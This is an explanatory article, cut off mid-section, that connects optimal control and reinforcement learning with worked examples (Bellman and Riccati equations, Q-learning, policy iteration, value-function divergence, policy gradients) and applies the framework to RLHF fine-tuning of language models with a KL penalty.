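# Reinforcement learning between control theory and machine learning, and its use in fine-tuning language models from human feedback

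## Optimal control, reinforcement learning and language models in one notation

Optimal control is the branch of engineering mathematics concerned with steering a system, such as an aircraft, a chemical plant or a heated room, over time at the lowest total cost. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that addresses the same problem, usually without a model of the system. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Developers of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to fit the models' answers to human preferences.

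Optimal control, reinforcement learning and language model fine-tuning share one family of equations, but each community uses its own vocabulary and takes different things as given. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) present a tutorial for both fields and still find a significant gap between control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers after decades of mutual influence.

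### Systems, policies and feedback

A dynamical system has a state, a set of available actions, and a rule for how the state changes. The state is the set of variables that describes the system at a given moment. The actions are the inputs through which a controller can influence it. The rule, which both fields call the dynamics, gives the next state from the current state and action. Control engineers usually write the state as $x$ and the action as $u$, and they treat the dynamics as a fixed function plus a disturbance:

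$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + \eta_t$$

The disturbance $\eta_t$ stands for everything the function leaves out, such as a gust of wind. Reinforcement learning researchers instead write $s$ for the state and $a$ for the action, and describe the next state by a probability distribution, $s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. The difference matters little, because a fixed function with a random disturbance also produces a probability distribution over next states.

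A policy is a rule that maps the current state to an action. Control engineers also call it a feedback law or a controller. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within 2 degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. One possible policy switches the heater on below 70°F and off above it. The thermostat can influence how fast the room warms or cools, but it can't change the physics that determines this.

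The alternative to a policy is a plan fixed in advance, which engineers call open-loop control. Suppose a room is 3 degrees below its target, and each unit of heating or cooling changes its temperature by 1 degree. The plan might be to add 3 degrees in the first period and nothing afterwards. If somebody opens a window in that period and the room loses 2 degrees, it stays 2 degrees too cold, because the plan doesn't use measurements. A feedback policy, or closed-loop control, measures the error $x$ in every period and applies $u = -x$, which corrects the 2-degree error one period later.

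Feedback can also make errors grow. Under the stronger rule $u = -2.5x$, each period turns an error of $x$ into $-1.5x$, so the 2-degree error grows to 3, then 4.5, then 6.75 degrees, on alternating sides of the target. This is why control engineers care so much about stability. Vernade and colleagues call a target stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it.

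### The principle of optimality and the Bellman equation

In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) argued for choosing each decision from the current state, or feedback, because it reduces computation as well as because it handles disturbances. The classical approach, as he described it, was to compute the return from every possible sequence of decisions and keep the best. With 10 options at each of 20 stages, that means $10^{20}$ sequences. Bellman objected that this search demands more information than necessary. Nobody needs to know today which decision will be right at stage 15; a general prescription for what to do now, given the current state, is enough. He added that when chance affects the outcomes, listing sequences becomes virtually impossible, but a prescription that depends on the state still works.

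Under Bellman's principle of optimality, whatever the initial state and first decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that the first decision produces. If the fastest road from Lyon to Lille runs through Paris, then the part from Paris to Lille is the fastest road between those two cities. Otherwise a driver could shorten the whole trip by taking a faster road from Paris.

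The principle becomes an equation once every state has a number attached to it. Let $J^*(x)$ be the lowest expected total cost from state $x$ onwards, which control engineers call the optimal cost-to-go. Then

$$J^*(x) = \min_u \big\{ c(x,u) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[J^*(x')] \big\}$$

where $c(x,u)$ is the cost of one period, $x'$ is the next state, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance outcomes, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of later costs. This is the Bellman equation. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives it in this cost form for systems with finitely many states, where $J^*$ is its only solution.

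For example, suppose a room is either cold or warm. Heating for one period makes it warm in the next, and leaving the heater off makes it cold. Each period, a cold room adds a discomfort cost of 3 and running the heater adds a cost of 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the solution is $J^*(\text{warm}) = 2$ and $J^*(\text{cold}) = 5$. In the warm state, heating has a total cost of $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, while switching off has a total cost of $0 + 0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$. Switching off adds no cost in the current period, but it is the worse choice because it leads to the cold state, which has a higher cost-to-go.

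Reinforcement learners state the problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor. The word "Markov" refers to a condition on the state, which must carry as much information about what happens next as the entire history would. The value function of a policy $\pi$ is the total discounted reward that one can expect from a state when $\pi$ selects all the actions, and it satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

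$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)$$

The Q-function fixes the first action and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$$

With costs counted as negative rewards, the optimal Q-values in the warm room are −2 for heating and −2.5 for switching off. In the cold room they are −5 and −5.5.

Barto explains in the introductory article *Reinforcement Learning* that a controller with the optimal Q-function can choose the best action without a model of where each action leads. The controller compares the Q-values for the current state and takes the action with the largest. If it had only the optimal value function, it would need a model to look one step ahead.

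Bellman's paper also describes a method, later called policy iteration, that reaches the optimum by repeatedly improving a policy. One guesses a policy, computes its costs, and then picks the action in each state that looks best given those costs. For example, the policy of never heating has a cost-to-go of 6 in the cold room and 3 in the warm one. Heating for one period and then returning to the old policy would cost 5.5 and 2.5, so the new policy is always to heat. A second round changes nothing, because that policy is already optimal. For a related allocation problem, Bellman showed that the returns never fall from one round to the next.

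### Trial and error, and the 1991 paper

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. A separate tradition, rooted in the psychology of animal learning, did without them. It drew in particular on Edward Thorndike's 1911 Law of Effect, according to which an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. In the early 1960s Donald Michie applied this principle to noughts and crosses. He built a learner from matchboxes, one for each position, with coloured beads for the possible moves, and added or removed beads after every game according to the result. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Anderson trained a program to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, using an actor, which selects actions, and a critic, which is a learned value function that evaluates them.

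The two traditions developed mostly separately until 1989, when Chris Watkins used Markov decision processes to analyse Q-learning, which estimates the optimal Q-function from experience. Two years later, at the American Control Conference in Boston, Sutton, Barto and Williams presented the connection to control engineers in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*. They began by dividing control problems into two classes. In regulation and tracking, the engineer knows the trajectory the system should follow, and stability is the main concern. In optimal control, the engineer knows only an objective. For example, it is easy to ask that a walking robot go forward, keep its balance and avoid damage, but nobody can specify in advance how its limbs should move.

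Adaptive control, which designs controllers that adjust themselves to a poorly known system, had dealt almost entirely with tracking. Sutton and colleagues wanted to extend it to optimal control, and they distinguished two ways to do this.

- An indirect method first estimates a model of the system from data and then computes the control rule from the model.
- A direct method determines the control rule without forming a model.

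In the two-state room, an indirect method would record how often heating a cold room makes it warm, do the same for the other three combinations of state and action, and solve the Bellman equation with the estimated probabilities. Q-learning keeps a value estimate for each of the four combinations and updates one of them after every period. These estimates contain information about the transitions, but only combined with the rewards that follow.

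The argument for direct methods was that they save computation. In linear tracking problems, computing a controller from a model is easy, so the choice of method matters little. In nonlinear optimal control it takes a great deal of computation, and an indirect method has to repeat the calculation whenever its model changes.

The evidence supported a narrower claim than the paper's title. Watkins's proof that Q-learning converges applied only to finite tables, whose memory needs grow with the number of state-action pairs, and required that every action continue to be tried in every state. Sutton and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew whether the guarantee holds when a neural network, or even a linear formula, replaces the table; for such cases they had encouraging simulations. They also did not treat the boundary between direct and model-based methods as strict. Their example of a hybrid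 was Sutton's Dyna architecture, which learns a model from real experience and applies the same direct learning rule to both real experience and experience simulated by the model.

Neural networks have since replaced the table in most applications. Bertsekas describes AlphaZero, the 2017 program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, as a straightforward approximate form of policy iteration, and credits its success to skilful implementation and great computing power. More recent work combines the two traditions. To control a simulated running robot with six joints, Vernade and colleagues use an actor-critic algorithm for optimisation, which learns the gait, and a classical adaptive controller for tracking, which makes the joints follow that gait and adjusts when the dynamics change.

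### Text generation as a control problem

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and repeats the procedure until the model produces a token that marks the end. In the notation above, the state $s_t$ is the prompt together with the tokens generated so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model itself. The transition appends the token:

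$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t)$$

The Markov condition holds automatically because the state is the history. The reward is usually zero until the text ends, when the whole answer receives a score $R(s_T)$, normally without discounting. Suppose a model must complete "The capital of Australia is", and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, the value of the state before the city's name is 0.6, and the Q-values are 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney".

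This is almost exactly the first case in Bellman's 1954 mathematical treatment, a process with deterministic transitions whose return depends only on the final state. The only difference is that the policy here picks its actions at random.

Lambert instead treats the complete answer as a single action and the prompt as the only state, with no transitions. Both descriptions give the same expected reward, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But only the token-by-token description has the intermediate states that a critic needs to estimate the expected reward partway through an answer.

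Bertsekas regrets that the fields use different terms and lists eighteen equivalent pairs. The course notes *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) have a similar table and treat the conversion as trivial, since cost is negative reward. The table below gives the most important pairs and what they mean for text.

| Optimal control | Reinforcement learning | Text generation |
|---|---|---|
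| System, or plant | Environment | The text and the rule that appends tokens |
| Controller, feedback law | Agent, policy $\pi$ | The language model |
| State $x$ | State $s$ | The prompt and the tokens so far |
| Control input $u$ | Action $a$ | The next token |
| Cost $c$ | Reward $r = -c$ | The score of the finished answer |
| Cost-to-go $J$ | Value function $V = -J$ | The expected score, given the text so far |
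| Q-factor | Q-function | The expected score after a particular next token |
| Finite-step trajectory | Episode | One complete answer |
| Model-free dynamic programming | Learning | Fine-tuning on sampled answers |

Regulator design and language model fine-tuning share this notation but differ in which part of the problem is unknown. An engineer who designs a regulator chooses the cost function, and the difficulty lies in the dynamics, because friction, payload and weather never quite match the model's assumptions. In text generation the dynamics are known exactly, since appending a given token to a given text always produces the same result. The difficulty is the reward. No formula exists for a helpful or tactful answer, so developers have to estimate the reward from human judgements.

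Knowing the dynamics exactly is of limited help. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, too many to enumerate. Dynamic programming saves work when many paths lead to the same state, but here no two paths do, because each state contains the full sequence of tokens that led to it. So developers sample answers and adjust the policy from the results, as in a direct method, even though they have a perfect model of the transitions. They usually handle the goal indirectly, by first estimating a model of what people prefer and then optimising the policy against it. Any error in that estimate passes into the policy.

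Two developments qualify the reversal. When a language model calls software tools or holds a long conversation, the next state includes a tool's output or a user's reply, so the dynamics become uncertain again. For mathematics or programming tasks, a checker can often verify the answer, so no learned reward is needed. Lambert describes training on such verifiable rewards as a newer development alongside RLHF, which remains the main method for qualities that are hard to specify.

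### KL divergence and RLHF

Because the estimated reward is only a stand-in, developers limit how far training may move the model from where it started. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that choose among the same tokens, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

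The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Take two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The divergence is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}$$

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is also not symmetric. With the same numbers, exchanging the two models gives 0.511 nats. The divergence is infinite if the policy gives positive probability to an answer that has probability zero under the reference model. The logarithm of the probability ratio for a text is a sum with one term per token, so the divergence between two models accumulates over the length of the answer.

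RLHF starts from a language model that already follows instructions. People compare alternative answers to the same prompts, and from their choices a second network, the reward model, learns to give any answer a score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, minus a penalty for its KL divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(s_T)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

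The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of distance relative to score. If the reward model gives "yes" a score of 1 and "no" a score of 0, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the expected score by 0.4. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is 0.37, so the shift is just worth making. At $\beta = 2$ the penalty is 0.74, so staying at 0.5 is better. Designers of regulators have long made a similar trade-off, using a cost function with one term that penalises distance from the target and another that penalises large control actions.

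## The linear quadratic regulator solved by value functions

The heated room with two states needed a table of only four Q-values. A real room's temperature can take infinitely many values, and no table can hold a separate estimate for each. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the best-known control problem with continuous states and an exact solution. An engineer can compute that solution from a model of the system, and a learning algorithm can find it from measurements.

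In LQR the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic, and the controller observes the whole state:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad c(x,u) = x^\top M x + u^\top N u$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state develops without control, and $B$ describes the effect of the control. The matrices $M$ and $N$ weight the penalties for distance from the target $x = 0$ and for control effort, respectively. The goal is to minimize the sum of these penalties over all future periods, without discounting.

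Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, uses LQR to compare learning methods, reasoning that a complicated method that fails on a simple problem probably has a flaw. He defends both of LQR's simplifications, linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Many systems are close to linear in the range where people operate them, partly because engineers work hard to make them so. Engineers also choose the cost function, so they may as well choose one that is easy to minimise.

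### From the Bellman equation to the Riccati equation

The smallest example has one state variable and one control, with dynamics $x' = x + u$ and cost $x^2 + u^2$. One can think of $x$ as the temperature error in a room and $u$ as the heating or cooling, which now has a price. The Bellman equation is

$$J^*(x) = \min_u \big\{ x^2 + u^2 + J^*(x+u) \big\}$$

The unknown here is a whole function. Suppose that it has the form $J^*(x) = Px^2$ for some number $P$. Then the expression in braces is $x^2 + u^2 + P(x+u)^2$. Its derivative with respect to $u$ is $2u + 2P(x+u)$, which is zero at

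$$u = -\frac{P}{1+P}\,x$$

Putting this control back into the braces gives $\left(1 + \frac{P}{1+P}\right)x^2$. This is again a number times $x^2$, so the guess works as long as the numbers on the two sides agree:

$$P = 1 + \frac{P}{1+P}$$

This is the Riccati equation of the scalar system. It simplifies to $P^2 - P - 1 = 0$, whose solutions are 1.618 and −0.618. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the cost-to-go is $1.618x^2$ and the optimal control is $u = -0.618x$. Each period leaves 38% of the error. The rule $u = -x$ would remove the whole error in one period, but its total cost is $2x^2$, because the larger control adds more to the cost than the smaller error removes.

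The same steps work for vectors, with a matrix $P$ in place of the number:

$$P = M + A^\top P A - A^\top P B\,(N + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A$$

The optimal control is $u = -Kx$, where the gain is $K = (N + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A$. In the scalar example, $K$ is 0.618.

Random disturbances don't change the gain. If a disturbance with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ enters the scalar system, the expected cost-to-go of the next state is $P(x+u)^2 + P\sigma^2$. The second term adds to the expected cost, but no choice of $u$ affects it.

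Value iteration solves the Riccati equation by repeated substitution. It puts a guess for $P$ into the right-hand side and uses the result as the next guess. Starting from $P = 0$, the next guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615, and they converge to 1.618. Near the solution, each substitution divides the remaining error by about 7. The $k$-th of these guesses is also the cost coefficient when $k$ periods remain. In the last period, control has a cost and no benefit, so the best choice is $u = 0$ and the cost is $x^2$. With two periods left, the best choice is $u = -0.5x$ and the total cost is $1.5x^2$.

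### Policy iteration as Newton's method

Policy iteration starts from a policy instead of a cost. Under the rule $u = -Kx$, each period multiplies the error by $1-K$. The total cost is then $P_K x^2$, with

$$P_K = \frac{1 + K^2}{1 - (1-K)^2}$$

This formula holds only if $1-K$ lies between −1 and 1. For the gain of 2.5, which made the temperature error grow in the earlier example, the total cost is infinite. So policy iteration must start from a stabilising gain, one under which the error dies out. It computes $P_K$, takes the control that minimises $x^2 + u^2 + P_K(x+u)^2$, which has the gain $P_K/(1+P_K)$, and repeats. Starting from $K = 1$, whose cost coefficient is 2, the next gains are 0.667 and 0.619. The table compares the cost coefficients with those of value iteration from the same starting point.

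| Step | Value iteration | Policy iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000000 | 2.000000 |
| 1 | 1.666667 | 1.625000 |
| 2 | 1.625000 | 1.618037 |
| 3 | 1.619048 | 1.618034 |

Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, explains this speed by reading policy iteration as Newton's method, the classical procedure for solving an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent. The right-hand side of the Riccati equation, $F(P) = 1 + P/(1+P)$, is a curve that bends downwards. The solution is the point where the curve meets the diagonal, where $F(P) = P$. If the gain is fixed at $K$, the right-hand side becomes a straight line instead:

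$$F_K(P) = 1 + K^2 + (1-K)^2 P$$

The Bellman equation takes the minimum over controls, so the curve is the lowest of these lines at each point. At $P = 2$ the best gain is 2/3, and its line, $13/9 + P/9$, is tangent to the curve there. Evaluating the policy means finding where this line meets the diagonal, at $P = 13/8 = 1.625$, which is exactly one Newton step from $P = 2$. Near the solution, the error after a Newton step is proportional to the square of the previous error, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles.

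The idea is older than modern reinforcement learning. Bertsekas credits Kleinman with the 1968 proof for linear systems in continuous time and Hewer with the 1971 discrete-time version. Kleinman credited Bellman and Kalaba with the one-dimensional case. Gargiani, Zanelli and colleagues proved in *Dynamic Programming Through the Lens of Semismooth Newton-Type Methods (Extended Version)* (2022) that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, policy iteration is a version of Newton's method for functions with kinks. The kinks are the points where the best action switches (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

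Bertsekas concludes that a controller looking one step ahead with an approximate cost-to-go also takes a Newton step, so its actual cost can be much closer to the optimum than the approximation was. In the example, the approximation $P = 2$ is off by 0.38, but the cost of the controller computed from it is off by only 0.007. He uses this to explain why AlphaZero plays much better when it searches ahead during a game than when it plays the move its trained network proposes. For chess this is an analogy, since nobody can compute how far the network's evaluations are from optimal play.

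The initial approximation also has to be good enough. For the unstable system $x' = 2x + u$ with the same cost, looking one step ahead with a guess $P$ gives $x' = \frac{2}{1+P}x$, so the error doesn't shrink if the guess is 1 or less. With $P = 0.5$, it grows by a third in every period. One round of value iteration raises the guess from 0.5 to 2.33, and the resulting controller shrinks the error by 40% per period. Looking two steps ahead with the original guess has the same effect. Bertsekas therefore recommends longer lookahead when a trained value function isn't accurate enough.

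### Q-learning, and fitting a Q-function to data

Everything so far has used the equation $x' = x + u$. A controller that has the Q-function can do without it. For the scalar system with the optimal cost-to-go,

$$Q(x,u) = x^2 + u^2 + 1.618(x+u)^2 = 2.618x^2 + 3.236xu + 2.618u^2$$

The three coefficients on the right are all that is needed to minimise over $u$. The derivative with respect to $u$, $3.236x + 5.236u$, is zero at $u = -0.618x$, the same control as before. The remaining problem is to learn the coefficients from experience.

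Q-learning does this with one observed transition at a time. After taking action $u$ in state $x$, paying the cost $c$ and arriving in state $x'$, the learner changes its estimate to

$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow Q(x,u) + \alpha\Big[c + \gamma \min_{u'} Q(x',u') - Q(x,u)\Big]$$

The step size $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. In the two-state room, suppose all estimates start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the learner heats a cold room. The cost is 4 and the next state is warm, where the estimates are still zero, so the estimate for heating a cold room rises from 0 to 2. It reaches the true value of 5 only after the estimates for the warm room are accurate, because the update relies on them. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "bootstrapping" for this use of one estimate to correct another.

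Watkins and Dayan published the full convergence theorem for tables in 1992. Besides requiring the learner to keep trying every action in every state, the theorem requires that rewards be bounded and that, for each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the second condition. The infinite sum lets the estimates recover from any starting point, and the finite sum of squares makes random errors average out. Watkins and Dayan argued that no method could guarantee finding the best policy with a weaker exploration requirement.

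LQR violates the theorem's assumptions. There are infinitely many states, and the cost $x^2$ has no upper bound. But the form of the Q-function is known, so the scalar problem has only three unknowns, the coefficients in $h_1x^2 + h_2xu + h_3u^2$. To evaluate the policy $u = -Kx$, a learner can use the fact that every transition must satisfy

$$Q_K(x,u) = c + Q_K(x', -Kx')$$

This is a linear equation in the three coefficients. For the policy $u = -x$, three transitions are enough:

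- At $x = 1$ the learner applies no control. The state stays at 1 and the cost is 1, which gives $h_2 - h_3 = 1$.
- At $x = 1$ it applies $u = -1$. The state moves to 0 and the cost is 2, which gives $h_1 - h_2 + h_3 = 2$.
- At $x = 0$ it applies $u = 1$. The state moves to 1 and the cost is 1, which gives $h_2 - h_1 = 1$.

The solution is $3x^2 + 4xu + 3u^2$, and its minimum is at $u = -\frac{2}{3}x$. Policy iteration computed the same gain from the model, but the learner never used the formula for the dynamics. It can reuse the three transitions to evaluate the new policy by changing $K$ in the equations.

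The three transitions determine the coefficients only because two of them deviate from the policy under evaluation, $u = -x$. If the learner had always applied that policy, each transition would have given the second equation again, and infinitely many sets of coefficients would have fit.

### Bradtke's result

Bradtke, in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation*, turned this procedure into an algorithm in the early 1990s. It applies the current control plus a random exploratory signal, fits the coefficients by least squares, computes a better gain from them and starts again. His theorem states that the gains converge to the optimal gain under these conditions:

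- The system is controllable, which means that suitable inputs can drive its state anywhere.
- The initial gain is stabilising.
- The inputs are persistently exciting, which means that they keep varying enough for the data to determine every coefficient.
- The algorithm collects enough data before each change of policy.

Bradtke tested the algorithm on a simulated flexible beam with 20 state variables and one control. The Q-function has 231 coefficients, and the algorithm collected 500 time steps of data for each policy. After eight policy updates, only rounding errors limited further improvement. Bradtke admitted that he couldn't say which signals meet the excitation condition. His random signal didn't strictly meet it, but it worked well. Bradtke, Ydstie and Barto later proved that the algorithm converges in *Adaptive linear quadratic control using policy iteration* (1994), and described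 the result as the first of its kind for a continuous problem.

Later algorithms still need varied inputs. *Model-Free Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Linear Quadratic Problems with Regime Switching* (2026) covers systems that jump at random between several sets of dynamics, and it still assumes persistent excitation, which here means that the data must contain enough independent equations. A system with $n$ state variables and $r$ controls needs $\frac{1}{2}[n(n+1) + 2nr + r(r+1)]$ of them, which is 3 for the scalar system and 231 for Bradtke's beam.

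Learning a Q-function also takes more data than learning a model. Recht points out that each time step provides one equation for the Q-function but one per state variable for the dynamics. For the beam, the matrices $A$ and $B$ have 420 entries, and each step gives 20 equations. Without noise, 21 sufficiently varied steps would therefore be enough to find the dynamics and then solve the Riccati equation, while the Q-function would need at least 231. For noisy systems, Recht compares only upper bounds on the error, and he calls the comparison suggestive.

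Bradtke's other result was negative. Policy iteration seems slow because it has to evaluate each policy before improving it. The Q-learning update skips this evaluation and estimates the optimal Q-function directly. Bradtke tried it on the scalar system with a discount factor of 0.9 and found that the equations had two solutions. One gives the correct gain of about 0.59, and the other gives the control $u = 1.7x$, which multiplies the error by 2.7 every period. In his experiments, the algorithm converged to either solution if its initial estimates were close enough to it.

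The false solution corresponds to the negative root of the Riccati equation. The engineer rejects that root because a cost can't be negative, but the update rule contains no such check. Policy iteration avoids the problem because a stabilising gain has only one Q-function.

### When learned value functions diverge

Bradtke's proof also requires the learner to fit a formula with exactly the same form as the true Q-function. For nonlinear systems nobody knows that form, so developers use a neural network or another flexible function with adjustable parameters. In 1991, Sutton and colleagues had left open whether Q-learning's guarantee still holds with such functions. The guarantee does not hold even when the value estimates are linear in their parameters.

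*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states, one parameter $\theta$, and a discount factor of 0.99. The system always moves from state 1 to state 2 and then stays there. All rewards are zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The learner estimates the value of state 1 as $\theta$ and the value of state 2 as $2\theta$, so both estimates are exactly right when $\theta = 0$.

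Suppose $\theta$ starts at 1. When the learner observes a move from state 1 to state 2, it compares its estimate of 1 for state 1 with the discounted estimate of 1.98 for state 2, and raises $\theta$ to close the gap. But this raises the estimate for state 2 twice as much as the estimate for state 1, so the gap widens. Observations from state 2 lower $\theta$ only slightly, because the estimate there is 2 and the target is 1.98. If 99% of the data comes from state 1, each update with a step size of 0.1 increases $\theta$ by almost 10% on average. After 50 updates $\theta$ is about 100, and it keeps growing.

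The failure needs three ingredients, which Sutton and Barto named the "deadly triad":

- **Function approximation.** One parameter serves both states. With a table, the estimate for state 2 would shrink to zero and the estimate for state 1 would follow.
- **Bootstrapping.** The learner corrects one estimate with another. If it used the rewards that actually followed, which are all zero, $\theta$ would shrink.
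- **Off-policy data.** The proportions of the two states in the data differ from those that the policy under evaluation would produce. A system left to itself would leave state 1 after one step, and the small corrections from state 2 would bring $\theta$ down to zero.

The third ingredient is harmless when values are stored in a table. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this to table updates not depending on how often each state occurs. With shared parameters, updates for frequent states can move the estimates for rare ones in the wrong direction.

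Baird published the classic counterexample in 1995, also with a small problem and a linear value function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that deep Q-networks combine all three ingredients. They represent the Q-function with a neural network, bootstrap, and learn from stored experience from older versions of the policy.

Bradtke's algorithm also bootstrapped and used exploratory data, but it solved for all coefficients together by least squares. The same approach works in the two-state example, where it finds the equations' only solution, $\theta = 0$, while the step-by-step update moves away from it. Neural networks have no comparable formula, so developers have to make the step-by-step updates more stable.

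The best-known remedy is a target network, a frozen copy of the value function that supplies the targets. The learner refreshes it only occasionally, so the targets stay fixed during each round of fitting. But this doesn't prevent divergence in the two-state example, where every round multiplies $\theta$ by 1.94 if the learner fits $\theta$ fully to the frozen targets before each refresh. According to the lecture note, a target network turns the update into a form of value iteration with a fitting step, which needs its own convergence guarantee.

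Other remedies limit the size of the estimates. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a version of Q-learning that combines a target network with truncation, which caps the estimates. This makes it provably stable for linear value functions, but its accuracy still depends on how well the chosen function can represent the true values. Regularisation instead pulls the estimates towards zero. In the two-state example, a pull slightly stronger than the average push of $0.97\theta$ would be enough. It does no harm there because the true values are zero, but in other problems it biases the estimates.

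Developers can also train on data from the current policy. In the 1990s, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that bootstrapped updates converge on such data if the policy is fixed and the value function is linear. This result doesn't extend to every method, and *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an example in which training on such data diverges. Q-learning has to find the best policy as well as evaluate it. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) reports that Q-learning with linear approximation is still guaranteed to converge only in special cases.

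## The same regulator solved by policy gradients

A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly, whereas Q-learning and policy iteration derive a controller from a value function. It starts with a rule that has adjustable parameters, such as the gain $k$ in $u = -kx$ or the weights of a neural network, and changes them in the direction that lowers the expected cost. In *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe this approach as one of the main methods of modern reinforcement learning and note its long history in control engineering.

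The hard part is finding the direction in which to change the gain, because any change alters the first control, which alters the next state, which alters the next control, and so on. An engineer with a model of the system can differentiate through this chain, but a learner without one has to estimate the gradient from observed trajectories.

### The log-derivative identity

Suppose that the policy picks its actions at random, with probabilities $\pi_\theta(u \mid x)$ that depend on the parameters $\theta$. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, $p_\theta(\tau)$ its probability and $C(\tau)$ its total cost. The expected cost is

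$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, C(\tau)$$

Changing $\theta$ changes how likely each trajectory is, but not what a given trajectory costs. The gradient is therefore $\sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\, C(\tau)$. A learner can't estimate this sum by sampling, because it doesn't weight the trajectories by their probabilities. The derivative of a logarithm supplies the missing weights. Since $\nabla \ln p = \nabla p / p$, one can replace $\nabla p$ with $p\, \nabla \ln p$, and the sum becomes an average:

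$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(\tau)\, \nabla \ln p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities and the system's transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\ln p_\theta(\tau) = \ln p(x_0) + \sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(u_t \mid x_t) + \sum_t \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)$$

Only the middle terms contain $\theta$, so the others, which were the only ones that required a model of the dynamics, disappear from the gradient. The dynamics still determine which trajectories occur, but the learner only has to observe the trajectories by running the policy and recording the states, actions and costs. It computes $\nabla \ln \pi_\theta$ from its own policy. Williams, who co-wrote the 1991 paper on direct adaptive optimal control, published this algorithm in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

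In the warm room from the two-state example, heating has a total cost of 2 and switching off has a total cost of 2.5. Let the policy heat with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and start at $\theta = 0$, where $p$ is 0.5. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for heating and −0.5 for switching off. A trial with heating gives the gradient estimate $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, and a trial without heating gives $2.5 \times (-0.5) = -1.25$. Their average is −0.125, which is the true gradient. Raising $\theta$ lowers the expected cost, so the learner should heat more often.

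### Variance, baselines and critics

The estimates are correct on average, but both are at least eight times as large as the gradient, and the one from heating has the wrong sign. The learner would need about 81 trials to bring the typical error of its average down to the size of the gradient.

Most of this variation comes from the cost of about 2 that the controller pays whatever it does. A baseline removes it. The learner subtracts a number $b$ from the cost before multiplying, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

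$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(u \mid x)\big] = b \sum_u \nabla \pi_\theta(u \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

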